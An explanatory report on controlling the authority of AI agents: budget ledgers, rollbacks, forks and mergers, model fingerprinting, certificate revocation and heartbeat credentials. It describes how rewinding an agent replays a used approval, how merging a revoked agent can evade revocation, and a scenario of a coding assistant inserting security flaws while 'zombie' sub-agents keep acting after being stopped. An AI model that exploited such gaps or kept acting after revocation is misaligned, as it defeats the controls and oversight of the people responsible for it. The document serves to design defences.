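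Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether rewinding an agent lets someone reuse a single-use approval. In their scenario, an employee gets a manager's approval for an agent to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent again has an approval with a valid signature, and has no memory of using it. When the approval service checked only the signature, both attempts succeeded. When the service kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The experiment is tiny, but the reason for the result is general. Using an approval doesn't change its signature, so only a record outside the agent can show that somebody has used it.

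Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to the agent's whole authority. Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent spent 60 of its 100 units and version 2 has spent another 30. The company finds version 2 careless and wants version 1 back, so it registers version 1's files as version 3, with version 2 as the parent. Version 3 needs a new approval and can receive at most 10 units, because the ledger records past spending and restoring the files does not change that record.

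If version 2 is compromised, the restored agent needs a fresh grant before it can keep working, whether the company revokes version 2 before or after the rollback. If the company revokes version 2 first, an ordinary rollback is impossible because version 3's lineage would include version 2. If it rolls back first, revoking version 2 also revokes version 3.

A rollback can also cause losses that the conservation rule allows. In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, an agent made a payment, crashed and resumed from a point before the payment. In all ten trials, it paid again under a new reference number. Ten trials without a restoration produced no duplicates. Zhu and Wang's ledger returns the original receipt when an agent repeats a request under the same ID, but a restored agent that uses a new ID appears to be making a new payment. The ledger accepts it if the balance is sufficient,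 so the company can pay one supplier twice and still spend less than 100 units.

Zheng and colleagues propose having another AI model check each request made after a restoration against a log of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent repeated a payment request, the model would return the recorded result, even if the reference number had changed. They have not yet built this, and the checking model could make mistakes or be misled by a disguised request.

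### Starting again with a fresh grant

A company may need authority that does not depend on the old lineage, for example after revoking a compromised version. Zhu and Wang call the procedure for granting it an independent re-root. An issuer who does not share a controller with the proposer issues a new grant, and an independent reviewer approves the agent. The ledger then creates a generation with no parent, so none of the old lineage entries apply to it. The agent can still run the same files.

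Deleting the parent's name from the old record would not have this effect, because the agent's permissions would still come from the old authority. The ledger requires a new grant, and somebody has to take responsibility for issuing it.

Before accepting one, the ledger also requires that the population have no active generations. If one agent is compromised and its ten siblings are healthy, the company has to retire the siblings before it can start again. It could avoid this by placing each agent in its own population, but the ledger would then no longer limit the agents' combined spending.

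The conservation rule applies to each grant separately. If an issuer approves a new 100 units after the agents have spent 90, the ledger will allow total spending of 190. Each population also has a permanent ceiling on its active permissions and balances, which no new grant can raise. A ceiling of 100 would limit what the agents could spend at any one moment, but not their total spending over several grants. If the company wants a lifetime limit, the issuer has to subtract earlier spending when setting the size of a new grant.

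### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove six main results, on the total, forks, revocation, the handover, rollback and self-approval. All six depend on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through a broker that checks the ledger. If the invoice agent has a bank password in its memory or a company card number in an old email, it can pay without the ledger, and the proofs do not cover that payment. This is a realistic danger, since the survey that Ganesan cites found thousands of secrets in public configuration files for agent tools.

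The proofs also assume that the ledger itself is never rolled back. An administrator who restored it from last night's backup would erase the record of today's spending and revocations. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report of a similar failure in HashiCorp Vault, which many companies use to store secrets. The report describes single-use tokens that reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

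The proofs also assume that the manifest includes every part that matters for security, that the ledger records every registered generation's full ancestry, and that nobody can forge its records. The list of who controls each reviewer must be accurate too. If the invoice agent's proposer secretly controls a supposedly independent reviewer, the ledger will accept that reviewer's approvals. Even an honest reviewer may be wrong, and an agent with poor judgement can spend its whole balance on forged invoices without breaking any of the proven rules.

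A common failure is for an engineer to copy a running agent along with its key without registering the copy. The ledger then treats both copies as the same generation, so they draw on one balance and their total spending cannot exceed it. However, the company can no longer tell which copy made a payment, and two copies are running where the grant may have allowed only one.

### Thirty-two cases and two public systems

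To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases, each with a correct answer fixed in advance. The ledger should accept 14 and reject 18. Twenty-four of the cases apply four kinds of change to each of six parts of an agent, such as its code, model route and memory rules. One change is harmless, one narrows the agent's permissions, one widens them and one weakens the controls. The other eight cases are a legitimate replacement, a fresh grant and six attacks, such as copying a budget to siblings and reviving an old grant through a rollback. No case specifically tests recombining two agents' permissions.

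They compared the full protocol with four simpler rules:

| Rule | Correct, out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue while its session lasts | 14 | Accepts all 18 violations |
| Reject any version that differs from the original | 18 | Rejects all 14 legitimate cases |
| Check each version against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Misses a budget copied to siblings and two violations involving lineage |
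| Revoke along recorded delegation links | 23 | Misses nine cases involving weakened controls, siblings, overlapping versions or rollback |
| Full protocol | 32 | None |

These scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. A program that accepted everything would score 14, the same as the session rule, and one that rejected everything would score 18, the same as the exact-match rule. The fixed-ceiling rule scores 29 because only three of the 32 cases exploit its weakness. It would have scored much lower if Zhu and Wang had included ten ways of copying a budget to siblings, and closer to perfect if they had included none. The table therefore shows which kinds of failure each rule permits, but not how often a company would encounter them.

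Zhu and Wang also wrote the simpler rules themselves, as abstractions of existing approaches, so the fixed-ceiling score, for example, does not measure Zhang and Zhang's full design. Because the same people designed the protocol and chose the attacks, 32 out of 32 mainly shows that the program does what its specification requires. An outside team trying to break it might find attacks that neither the specification nor the cases cover.

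The crash tests are more informative about the one-step handover. Zhu and Wang killed the ledger's process at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement to disk. After restarting, the ledger had the complete old state in 12 cases and the complete new state in four, so it never had both versions active or neither. These tests cover one ledger saving files on one machine, and a ledger spread over several machines could fail in other ways.

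In a separate check of the accounts, agents spent 90 tokens of a 100-token grant before a replacement, and the successor could spend only the remaining 10. Zhu and Wang also ran each of the 32 cases through two different interfaces, and an independent program examined the logs from these 64 runs. It accepted all the genuine logs and rejected 28 that Zhu and Wang had falsified, even though they had recalculated the digests to make the false logs look intact.

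They then connected the ledger to two public systems. One was the OurArk project, which includes Enoch, the agent that Zhao and Zhao moved between hosts and models. OurArk's software created a descendant, which restarted as a new process and ran 753 inherited tests, with five skipped and no failures. The ledger then transferred authority to the descendant, allowed it to act, and rejected the same action when the predecessor attempted it.

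The other was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents improve themselves by modifying their own code. Zhu and Wang used its editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, restarted the changed agent, and got the same result from the ledger. They did not let the system evolve by itself, which would have required outside AI models and other resources. They also repeated the 32 cases around each system, but these do not count as 64 observations of agents changing themselves. The experiments show that the ledger can be connected to software that other people wrote, but not how well it would work with an agent that made hundreds of unpredictable changes.

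The prototype checks that an approval names the right generation and a reviewer with a different listed controller. It verifies no signatures, though, so an agent that could reach the ledger might pose as an independent reviewer. The proofs assume this cannot happen, and a company would need to add certificates and key checks to make that assumption true.

### The cost of asking the ledger every time

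For payments, the extra work may be modest, because the payment service already has to look up a balance before it pays and could keep the ledger itself. The burden grows when agents use many outside services, because each service has to send its requests through a broker. Zhu and Wang tested whether the ledger's decisions are correct but did not measure its speed. The ledger handles a population's actions one after another, so if each took five milliseconds, it could handle at most 200 a second.

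Frequent payments could also delay a population's updates. Every payment changes the population's version number, and the ledger's reservation for a replacement is valid only until that number changes. If B keeps paying invoices while the company is replacing A, the reservation can become invalid before the handover. The company would then have to try again or pause B.

When the ledger is unavailable, no agent can perform a protected action. Even a ledger that works 99.9% of the time would be down for nearly nine hours a year. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no system can safely let agents keep spending a shared balance during an outage.

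To prove this, suppose A and B both know that one unit remains, and then lose contact with the ledger and each other. Because they are meant to keep working during the outage, A must be able to pay if only A receives an invoice, and the same is true of B. Now suppose both receive invoices. A can't distinguish this from the case where only A has one, so it pays. B pays for the same reason, and together they spend two units when only one was left.

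The alternative is to divide the balance before the outage. If A gets 45 units and B gets 30, each can spend its share without contacting the other. Database designers have long used this method. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter in which each copy of a database holds a number of rights to reduce a shared total. In its example, one copy starts with 30 rights, transfers 10 to each of two others and uses 5 itself. It can use the remaining 5 without contacting the other copies, and it rejects any request beyond that.

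*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and applies a similar idea inside a single program. It represents a budget as an object that the program can hand over or split but cannot duplicate. The programming language, Rust, rejects code that uses a budget after handing it over. This prevents accidental copying with almost no overhead, but any part of the program allowed to create budgets can still create a new one. The method also does not protect agents that run as separate programs on different machines.

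Fixed shares leave money unused when the work is uneven. If the company gives ten agents 10 units each, an agent with a 12-unit invoice cannot pay it, even if the other nine are idle and have 90 units between them. Moving units between agents requires contact, which they lack during an outage.

Lost replies cause further waste. Suppose a grant allows two paid actions, one each for agents A and B. B uses its action. A sends a payment but gets no reply, so after a minute the software treats the payment as failed and returns A's action to the common pool. B uses that action too, and then A's payment goes through. The agents have now performed three actions under a grant for two. Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because A cannot tell a slow payment from a failed one.

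Zhu and Wang therefore keep the unit out of use until the payment service either supplies a receipt or proves that it did not accept the payment and never will. If the service can do neither, the unit may be unusable for good. With a 100-unit budget, losing the use of a few units is a small sacrifice for a firm limit. The loss is greater for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases from services that cannot give such proof, and the company may prefer to accept an occasional overrun.

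Dividing the balance in advance also weakens the ledger's control over revocation. If an agent can spend its share without contacting the ledger, it can keep spending after the company revokes its authority, until the service it pays learns of the revocation.

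## Merging: what authority a combined agent should receive

A merger combines two agents into one, the reverse of a fork. Zhu and Wang's single-parent protocol and its proofs exclude mergers, but engineers can combine agents in several ways. The old credentials often keep working afterwards.

Suppose the company has a support agent that may read customer records and a marketing agent that may send email to outsiders. It now wants one agent that answers customers' questions by email.

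### Four kinds of merger

Engineers can average the weights of two models that have the same architecture. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other, an equal average is 0.25. The new file has its own digest, so a credential tied to either original model's weights does not cover it. The original models still have their files, keys and certificates, and both can keep running.

Two teams may instead change separate copies of one agent's code and then merge the branches. The weight digest still matches if both copies use the same model. The merged code's digest normally matches neither branch's, but a manifest that lists only tools, like Zhou's, stays the same if the teams changed only the code around the tools. Version-control systems such as Git record both parents of a merged version. That record shows where the code came from but grants no permissions.

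Pooling memories is harder to notice. If an engineer copies the support agent's notes into the marketing agent's memory, the marketing agent's code, prompt, tools and weights stay the same. Zhu and Wang's manifest includes the rules for memory but not its contents, so it still matches the marketing agent. That agent can now email a customer's details to an outsider, even though it never had permission to read customer records. Access was checked when the support agent read the record, and no system repeats the check when the engineer copies the notes.

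The company can also leave both agents as they are and put them under one controller, a program that assigns their tasks and passes results between them. The controller could have the support agent look up a record and the marketing agent send it out. Zhu and Wang's rules would still require a single grant, existing or new, to cover the whole action.

| Merger | What remains of the parents | Weight digest | Manifest |
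|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Both agents, with their own keys | Matches neither parent | Matches neither if it includes a weight digest; may match if it lists only a model name |
| Joined code | Both old branches, until the company retires them | Matches if both used the same model | Changes if it covers the code that differs |
| Pooled memories | Both agents, at least one with new memories | Matches | Matches unless it covers the contents of memory |
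| One controller | Both agents, unchanged | Matches for both | Matches for both; the controller needs its own |

The two easiest ways to merge agents are pooling their memories and adding a controller. Neither changes any digest, so a company that relies on digests to detect mergers will miss both.

### Union, intersection or a fresh grant

If the company builds a single merged agent, it could give the agent every permission that either parent had. The agent could then read customer records and email them to outsiders, which neither parent could do alone.

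Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to do something forbidden and still be able to do it once combined. The proof uses rules that apply only when an agent has several capabilities at once. Here the rule would be

{read customer records, send outside email} → {leak customer records}

Each parent has only one of the two capabilities on the left, so the rule applies to their union but to neither parent alone. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known for decades that permissions can become dangerous in combination. The useful part is the method of checking, in which the company lists the smallest forbidden combinations once and then tests any proposed union against the list. The test will miss any combination that nobody thought to include.

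In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts, pass inspection individually but are risky together. An agent with two skills has the capabilities of both. They took 651 skills that had passed inspection from a public registry, which make 211,575 pairs. An automatic scan for ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files while having network access, flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After a human audit of 200 pattern matches, they estimated that only 18.2% of the matches were real risks. With a further assumption about how the matches overlap, this comes to about 4% of all pairs.

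An agent that has a dangerous combination might never use it. When Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The model largely determines whether an agent does what its combination allows, so a union that causes no trouble with one model could cause a leak after the company switches to another.

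Intersection gives the merged agent only the permissions that both parents had. The support and marketing agents have none in common, so their merged agent could do nothing. Merging active siblings in Zhu and Wang's prototype would always have this result, because they never share a permission.

Intersection is also not completely safe if the merger pools memories. For example, one agent's memory might link patients' names to code numbers, while another's links those code numbers to diagnoses. If both agents have the same permission to publish reports within the company, intersection removes nothing. The merged agent can then publish a list of patients' names and diagnoses, which neither parent could have written.

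The third option is to ignore the parents' permissions and have an issuer decide what the new agent needs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes one of the few published schemes that allow two or more parents, and it takes this approach to inheritance. An owner can build an agent from approved parts of several others, including their prompts, tested skills and tool descriptions. By default, the new agent does not inherit its parents' credentials, login sessions, signing keys, permissions or raw private conversations.

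With a fresh grant, the issuer can let the merged agent send a customer's record only to that customer's email address. The union or intersection of the original agents' permissions cannot produce this rule, because the rule ties the data to the recipient. To enforce the rule, the email service must be able to identify whose data a message contains, even if the data has been paraphrased.

A fresh grant also takes time to review, and a hurried issuer may approve everything the parents had. The company can reduce this risk by running the forbidden-combination test on every proposed grant. It could give the merged agent any permissions its parents all shared during the review.

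### Adding two budgets

Budgets are simpler because units can be added. Suppose two sibling agents have 40 and 30 units left from one grant of 100, and the other 30 units have been spent. The merged agent can receive at most 70 units, and only if both siblings retire in the same transaction that activates it. Past spending plus active balances would then be:

- 30 + 70 = 100 if both siblings retire
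- 30 + 40 + 70 = 140 if only the sibling with 30 units retires
- 30 + 40 + 30 + 70 = 170 if both keep running

The conservation rule for forks therefore also applies to mergers, as long as the new balance is no larger than the sum of the two it replaces. Giving the merged agent only the smaller balance, by analogy with intersection, would be safe but would waste the other 40 units. If the company wants to keep the 40-unit sibling running with its full balance, the merged agent can have only the other sibling's 30.

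If the parents' budgets come from different grants, the ledger should keep the two balances separate. For example, the sales department may have granted 40 units for advertising and the support department 30 for refunds. A single balance of 70 would let the agent spend the support department's money on advertising. The ledger also would not show how much to remove if one department withdrew its grant.

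A company using the existing protocol can approximate a merger by registering the combined agent as the successor of one parent and retiring the other. The combined agent can then receive up to 40 units from the first parent, but the second parent's 30 are lost. This workaround controls the budget but creates a problem when somebody wants to revoke the second parent.

### Revoking one of two parents

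The most direct way to extend Zhu and Wang's rule for revoking ancestors is to give an agent M, merged from A and B, both lineages:

lineage(M) = lineage(A) ∪ lineage(B) ∪ {M}

Revoking either A or B then disables M, even if M needs nothing from the revoked parent. Repeated mergers increase this risk. If each ancestor has an independent 5% chance of revocation in a year, an agent with ten ancestors has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of losing its authority that year.

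If M has neither lineage, an operator can use a merger to evade a revocation. Suppose the company revokes B because someone has planted false supplier accounts in B's memory. The operator merges B with a harmless agent, registers M under a new name, and keeps using the same false accounts. The ledger has no entry connecting M to B.

The single-parent workaround leaves much the same gap. Zhu and Wang's formal model allows a separate source record, which shows where an agent's code came from but doesn't affect its authority. If the merged agent M is registered as A's successor and B is listed only as a source, revoking B does not block M. The proofs still hold because M has no authority from B, but M may still contain B's faulty code. Only the reviewer who approved M could have stopped that.

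A compromise is to record both lineages and label each permission and balance with the parent it came from. Revoking B would then remove only what M received through B. *VERA* (2026) has a similar aim for delegation, where one agent may hold authority from several others at once. In one of its examples, a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same task agent. *VERA* notes that ordinary certificate revocation withdraws a whole credential, and it aims instead to revoke the authority from one source while preserving the rest.

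Whether partial revocation is enough depends on why the company revoked B. If a department has withdrawn its permission, the company only needs to remove B's share from M. If B's code or memory was compromised, M may misuse A's permissions as well, so the company should suspend M entirely and examine it. The company can restore M's authority later with an independent new grant. The revocation record must therefore include the reason, and the ledger must show which parts of M came from B.

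Parents can also help to authenticate these records. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording delegation between organisations. In two of them, only the child's side signs the link to its parent, so anyone who steals the child's key can falsely name a reputable parent. In the third, the parent must sign too, so the false claim fails. A merged agent's record could likewise require signatures from both parents. This would prevent false claims of parentage, but an operator could still hide a revoked parent by leaving it out of the record.

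### Finding the parents of an averaged model

If the operator merged the models by averaging their weights, the merged model may contain evidence of an undeclared parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models by sampling their weights at fixed positions, which requires reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical seven-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes.

Two positions are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the weights there are (10, 10) in a base model, (12, 10) in parent A and (10, 15) in parent B. Both parents are fine-tuned versions of the base. The suspect model has (11.2, 12). Subtracting the base leaves:

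- parent A: (2, 0)
- parent B: (0, 5)
- suspect: (1.2, 2)

The suspect model has 0.6 of A's change from the base model and 0.4 of B's, which suggests a 60:40 merger. In real models, the parents' weights are so similar that comparing them directly gives mostly noise. Subtracting the base model's weights exposes the differences. The software fits the proportions over about 500,000 positions.

For one merger with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones. For another, whose mixture varied by layer, the estimated and true curves had a correlation of 0.999. To decide whether a merger took place, Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much the fit improves when they add a second parent. An exact merger scores close to 1, but one fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tuned model that is not a merger can score 0.25 by chance, so they set the threshold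 at 0.30. Both scores are close to the threshold, and an operator who trains the merged model for longer might push its score below it.

The method also works only if the hidden parent is among its candidates. It rejects mergers that change the number of layers, and it cannot detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares patterns in the models' attention, which is how they relate words to one another. Its similarity scores were at least 0.95 for every parent of a weight merger. For a model that combined others through their outputs, the scores were about 0.79 for two parents with different weights, while comparing the weights directly gave 0.02 or less. These scores do not measure how often the method detects a parent, and unrelated models may also have some similarity.

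A developer can prepare for this by training a fingerprint into a model, usually a secret question with an unusual answer. Several experiments tested whether such fingerprints survive averaging:

- In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), between 95.1% and 97.6% of the fingerprints survived when the fingerprinted model made up 90% of the merger.
- In *FPEdit* (2025), the success rate was 99–100% when the fingerprinted model's share was at least 80%, but only 58.0% at 70%.
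- In *DNF* (2026), fingerprints made by a method called HashChain had largely disappeared when the share fell to 50% or 60%, depending on how the models were merged. Fingerprints that used rare tokens lasted much better.
- In *CTCC* (2025), HashChain already failed at 80%.

The two results for HashChain show how much the outcome depends on the experimental set-up. A survival rate of 58% may still be useful if the developer has planted many fingerprints. If ten fingerprints each have a 58% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.42¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because one merger may destroy them all.

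A fingerprint identifies only the model an agent runs on, so if the revoked agent ran on a popular open model, thousands of unrelated agents would match it. A match is useful mainly when the revoked agent had its own fine-tuned weights, and even then it justifies an investigation, not automatic revocation. Fingerprints also don't show whether code was merged or memories were pooled. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, because more than 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, have no documented parent, according to a finding cited by Bin Adil and Aamir.

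### The precedent of merged companies

Financial regulators already have a system for tracking company mergers. Each company has a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, in a public register that the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages. Under GLEIF's *State Transition and Validation Rules for Common Data File formats* (2025), when companies A and B combine to form C, C gets a new identifier, and the register's issuers mark both old records as retired and name C as the successor. If B absorbs A, the issuers retire only A's record, and B keeps its identifier.

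Retiring an identifier is final, but its record stays public so that people can still interpret old contracts and reports. At least some verifiers check whether an identifier has been retired. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the EU's derivatives-reporting rules accept a new report only if the submitting company's identifier is issued, lapsed or in transfer, so a retired identifier would fail.

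Broadly the same procedure would suit agents. It would retire both parents, give the merged agent a new identifier and keep the old records. But GLEIF's successor links run from A and B to C. In its example, C's record mentions the merger but does not list A and B. A payment service checking a merged agent needs links from that agent back to its parents, so that it can find out whether anyone has revoked either of them.

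The updates can also happen at different times. In the same example, the merger takes effect on 19 April, one issuer retires A's record on 20 April and another retires B's on 20 May. Both records show the merger as pending from March, but B's still looks active for a month after B ceases to exist. Manolova (2025), in *Transforming Data into Opportunities*, reports an average delay of 1.6 days for recently completed events of all kinds, during which an agent could make thousands of payments. That average covers only events that took effect after 1 November and were in the register by about the end of the month, so it excludes the longest delays.

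The comparison with company mergers fails more seriously over what happens to the parent agents. When two companies merge into a third, the law ends their separate existence and normally passes their contracts and debts to the successor. But retiring a parent agent's record does not stop the agent or delete its key. Company mergers also leave public filings that an issuer can check, whereas an engineer can pool two agents' memories by copying a file, without any public filing.

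An LEI is also only an identifier, so naming a successor transfers no permission to spend money. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the revocation rules for its signed digital version of the LEI. The company's representatives can sign a revocation request, or the issuer can revoke the credential through a separate involuntary process. The rules include no specific step for a merger, so retiring the company's record and revoking its credential remain separate tasks. If GLEIF revokes an issuer's own credential, verifiers must reject every company credential from that issuer once a 90-day grace period ends.

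The categories took years to develop too. The register recognises 20 types of event, and in 2026 its regulators, the ROC, proposed combining several of them, including three that cover ways a company can split. Agent registries have no agreed list of event types. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would avoid part of the problem, since two AIs could merge inside one without changing who was legally responsible, but the A-corp would still have to decide which narrower permissions the merged AI should receive.

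## How a revocation takes effect, and how long it takes

If somebody steals the invoice agent's private key, revoking the certificate stops the thief only once the payment service is notified of the revocation. The revocation delay is the time between the decision to revoke and the last moment a verifier still accepts the credential. It can range from less than a second to more than six months, depending on how verifiers receive revocation information and how long they keep using old information.

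### Revocation lists

A certificate revocation list is a signed file containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates. It takes effect in four steps:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. At the next scheduled time, the issuer signs a new list and publishes it on a web server.
3. The payment service downloads the new list when its own copy is due for replacement.
4. For each payment order, the payment service looks for the signer's serial number in its copy.

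The last step needs no network connection, so payments continue if the issuer's server fails. But each of the other steps adds to the delay. If an administrator takes five minutes to record the revocation, the issuer publishes a list every four hours and the payment service downloads it every hour, a thief could have just over five hours to use the credential. Red Hat's *Changing the CRL update interval* gives four hours as the default publishing interval for its identity-management software and explains how to shorten it to an hour.

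Revocation on the public web can be much slower. CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) sets out the rules that certificate issuers and browser makers have agreed for websites. An issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key has leaked, and within five days for problems such as misuse or inaccurate details. It must publish an updated list of revoked certificates within 24 hours of recording a revocation. The rules do not allow the list to show a certificate as suspended. A company that wants to suspend an agent while it tests a new model would therefore have to suspend the agent's tokens or use its own issuer, which these rules do not cover.

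Complete lists are also large. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 megabytes. Google's Chrome downloads a hand-picked selection that covers about 1% of the four million revocations. Since version 137, Firefox has downloaded a compressed encoding of all the revocations that appear in public certificate logs. It updates this encoding every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla includes every revocation because about half have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

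### Asking the issuer

The payment service can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check a single certificate instead of downloading a list. It sends the certificate's serial number to a server that the issuer runs or has approved. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the time it expires.

An online answer can be out of date because a verifier can reuse it until it expires. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, it must be valid for at least eight hours and at most ten days. A visitor to a website could therefore rely on older information than a company that downloads its own list every hour.

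The web is now abandoning these checks. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional for issuers and revocation lists compulsory. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, closed its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, explains that each request revealed to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service had also become expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Mozilla found that a check typically delayed a new connection by 100 milliseconds. In September 2026, all 26 members voting on CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC104* (2026) agreed to stop requiring the certificate field that can hold an OCSP server's address.

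These objections are weaker inside one company, which already knows what its agents are doing. But if an outside firm issues the agents' certificates, that firm would learn from OCSP requests which services each agent uses and when.

*OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies a similar method for access tokens, called introspection. The invoice agent sends its token to the payment service, which forwards it to the issuer over an encrypted connection. The issuer replies whether the token is active, and can add what the token permits, who authorised it and which program received it. If the payment service checks with the issuer for every order, a revocation takes effect as soon as the issuer records it. If the service saves time by reusing each reply for five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to five minutes after that.

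With a status list, a verifier can check a credential without revealing to the issuer which one it is checking. The issuer gives each credential a position in a string of bits, and changes the bit at that position to revoke the credential. The verifier downloads the whole string and looks up one bit. A million credentials need a million bits, or 125 kilobytes before compression. But as Deochake (2026) notes in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, the verifier has to fetch the list over a network, so it will not learn of new revocations during an outage.

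### Letting credentials expire

An issuer can avoid sending revocation notices by signing credentials that expire quickly. It then withdraws an agent's authority by not signing the next credential. The verifier needs only a clock to enforce the expiry.

The web is also moving to shorter certificate lifetimes. The maximum for a new website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and, according to the timetable published by the security writer Helme, will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which introduced these limits, argues that relying on revocation alone is untenable, because issuers do not always revoke on time and status checks can be slow or incomplete. It adds that a certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it, and becomes less reliable with age. This is even more true of a certificate for an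 agent whose prompt and tools change every week.

Under the 2023 ballot, issuers need not revoke a website certificate that lasts at most ten days, or seven if they signed it after mid-March 2026. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents them as an answer to unreliable revocation, which can leave some users exposed to a stolen key for up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, reports that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, although it will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

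### How much an agent can do before the revocation takes effect

The number of actions possible during a revocation delay is the delay in seconds multiplied by the number of requests per second. One model might make about one request per second, while a group of copies or a thief's script could make a hundred.

| Longest delay | At 1 request a second | At 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a short-lived token) | 300 | 30,000 |
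| 1 hour (an ordinary access token) | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| 4 hours (the interval between lists) | 14,400 | 1.44 million |
| 160 hours (the shortest Let's Encrypt certificate) | 576,000 | 57.6 million |
| 10 days (a stored OCSP answer) | 864,000 | 86.4 million |
| 200 days (a website certificate that nobody checks) | 17.3 million | 1.7 billion |

These delays are tolerable for a website partly because a thief who has its key must still divert visitors to a fake copy of the site. But a thief with an agent's key can send requests directly to the payment service.

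A spending limit reduces the damage, but quick revocation is still needed. If the invoice agent can spend 75 units without contacting the central ledger, a thief who spends one unit a second will use them all in 75 seconds. A revocation that takes effect after 40 seconds would save 35 units, while one that takes five minutes would save none. Reading confidential files doesn't use up the balance, so the revocation delay may be the only limit on how much a thief can read.

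### Heartbeats from parent to child

Deochake designed heartbeat credentials for agents that start other agents. In one scenario, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, then begins to introduce security flaws. The operator stops the assistant, but each sub-agent still has a one-hour token and continues to deploy faulty code. Deochake calls these "zombie agents". With heartbeat credentials, sub-agents can act only while their parent keeps sending them fresh signed messages.

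Each agent has an identity key pair. From its private key, software derives a separate key pair for signing heartbeats, and a secret for creating children's keys. For a child with the ID c, the parent computes:

- c's private key = derive(the parent's child-key secret, c)
- c's binding = H(the parent's heartbeat public key, c)

H is a digest function. The child's credential contains its public key and the binding, which ties it to this parent. Because the derivation always gives the same result, the parent can compute every child's private key. Anyone who steals the parent's secret can do the same, so a child's signature does not prove that the child made the request.

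Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds. The parent numbers these intervals, signs a digest of its heartbeat public key and the current interval's number, and sends the result to its children.

When a child wants to pay an invoice, the payment service sends it a fresh random number. The child signs this number together with the interval number and the parent's heartbeat signature. The payment service then checks that:

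1. the heartbeat is at most three intervals old
2. the heartbeat's signature matches the parent's heartbeat public key
3. the binding in the child's credential matches this parent and this child
4. the child's own signature is valid

The payment service needs only a clock and the parent's heartbeat public key, which it must have stored beforehand. To revoke the children's authority, the company stops the parent. No message has to reach the children or the payment service. Deochake proves the following bound:

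revocation delay ≤ freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a 30-second window and 10-second intervals, the delay is at most 40 seconds plus the clock error. Suppose the parent sends the heartbeat for interval 5 at second 50 and the company stops the parent immediately afterwards. The payment service accepts this heartbeat until the end of interval 8, at second 90, so the delay is 40 seconds. If the company had stopped the parent at second 59, the delay would have been 31 seconds. In either case, a payment service whose clock is one second slow would accept the heartbeat for one second longer.

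A revoked agent that makes one request a second can take up to 40 more actions in 40 seconds, compared with 3,600 under a one-hour token. This is the 90-fold improvement that Deochake reports, but it assumes that the verifier never uses introspection to check the one-hour token. A 40-second token would give the same bound, but each child would have to contact the issuer every 40 seconds. With heartbeats, one signature from the parent keeps all its children working.

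### What the heartbeat tests found

In the largest test of a hierarchy, Deochake stopped the root agent in a group of 49. The 48 agents below it (three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers) all lost their authority within 16 seconds. The upper bound for the settings used was 20 seconds. In a smaller test, a grandchild agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the bound of eight. The excess may come from how the test measured time, but a company should allow a small margin above the bound.

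Another test used five workers running GPT-4o-mini. After the orchestrator stopped, workers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were valid for almost another hour. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. Deochake also instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried ten more calls, and all of them failed.

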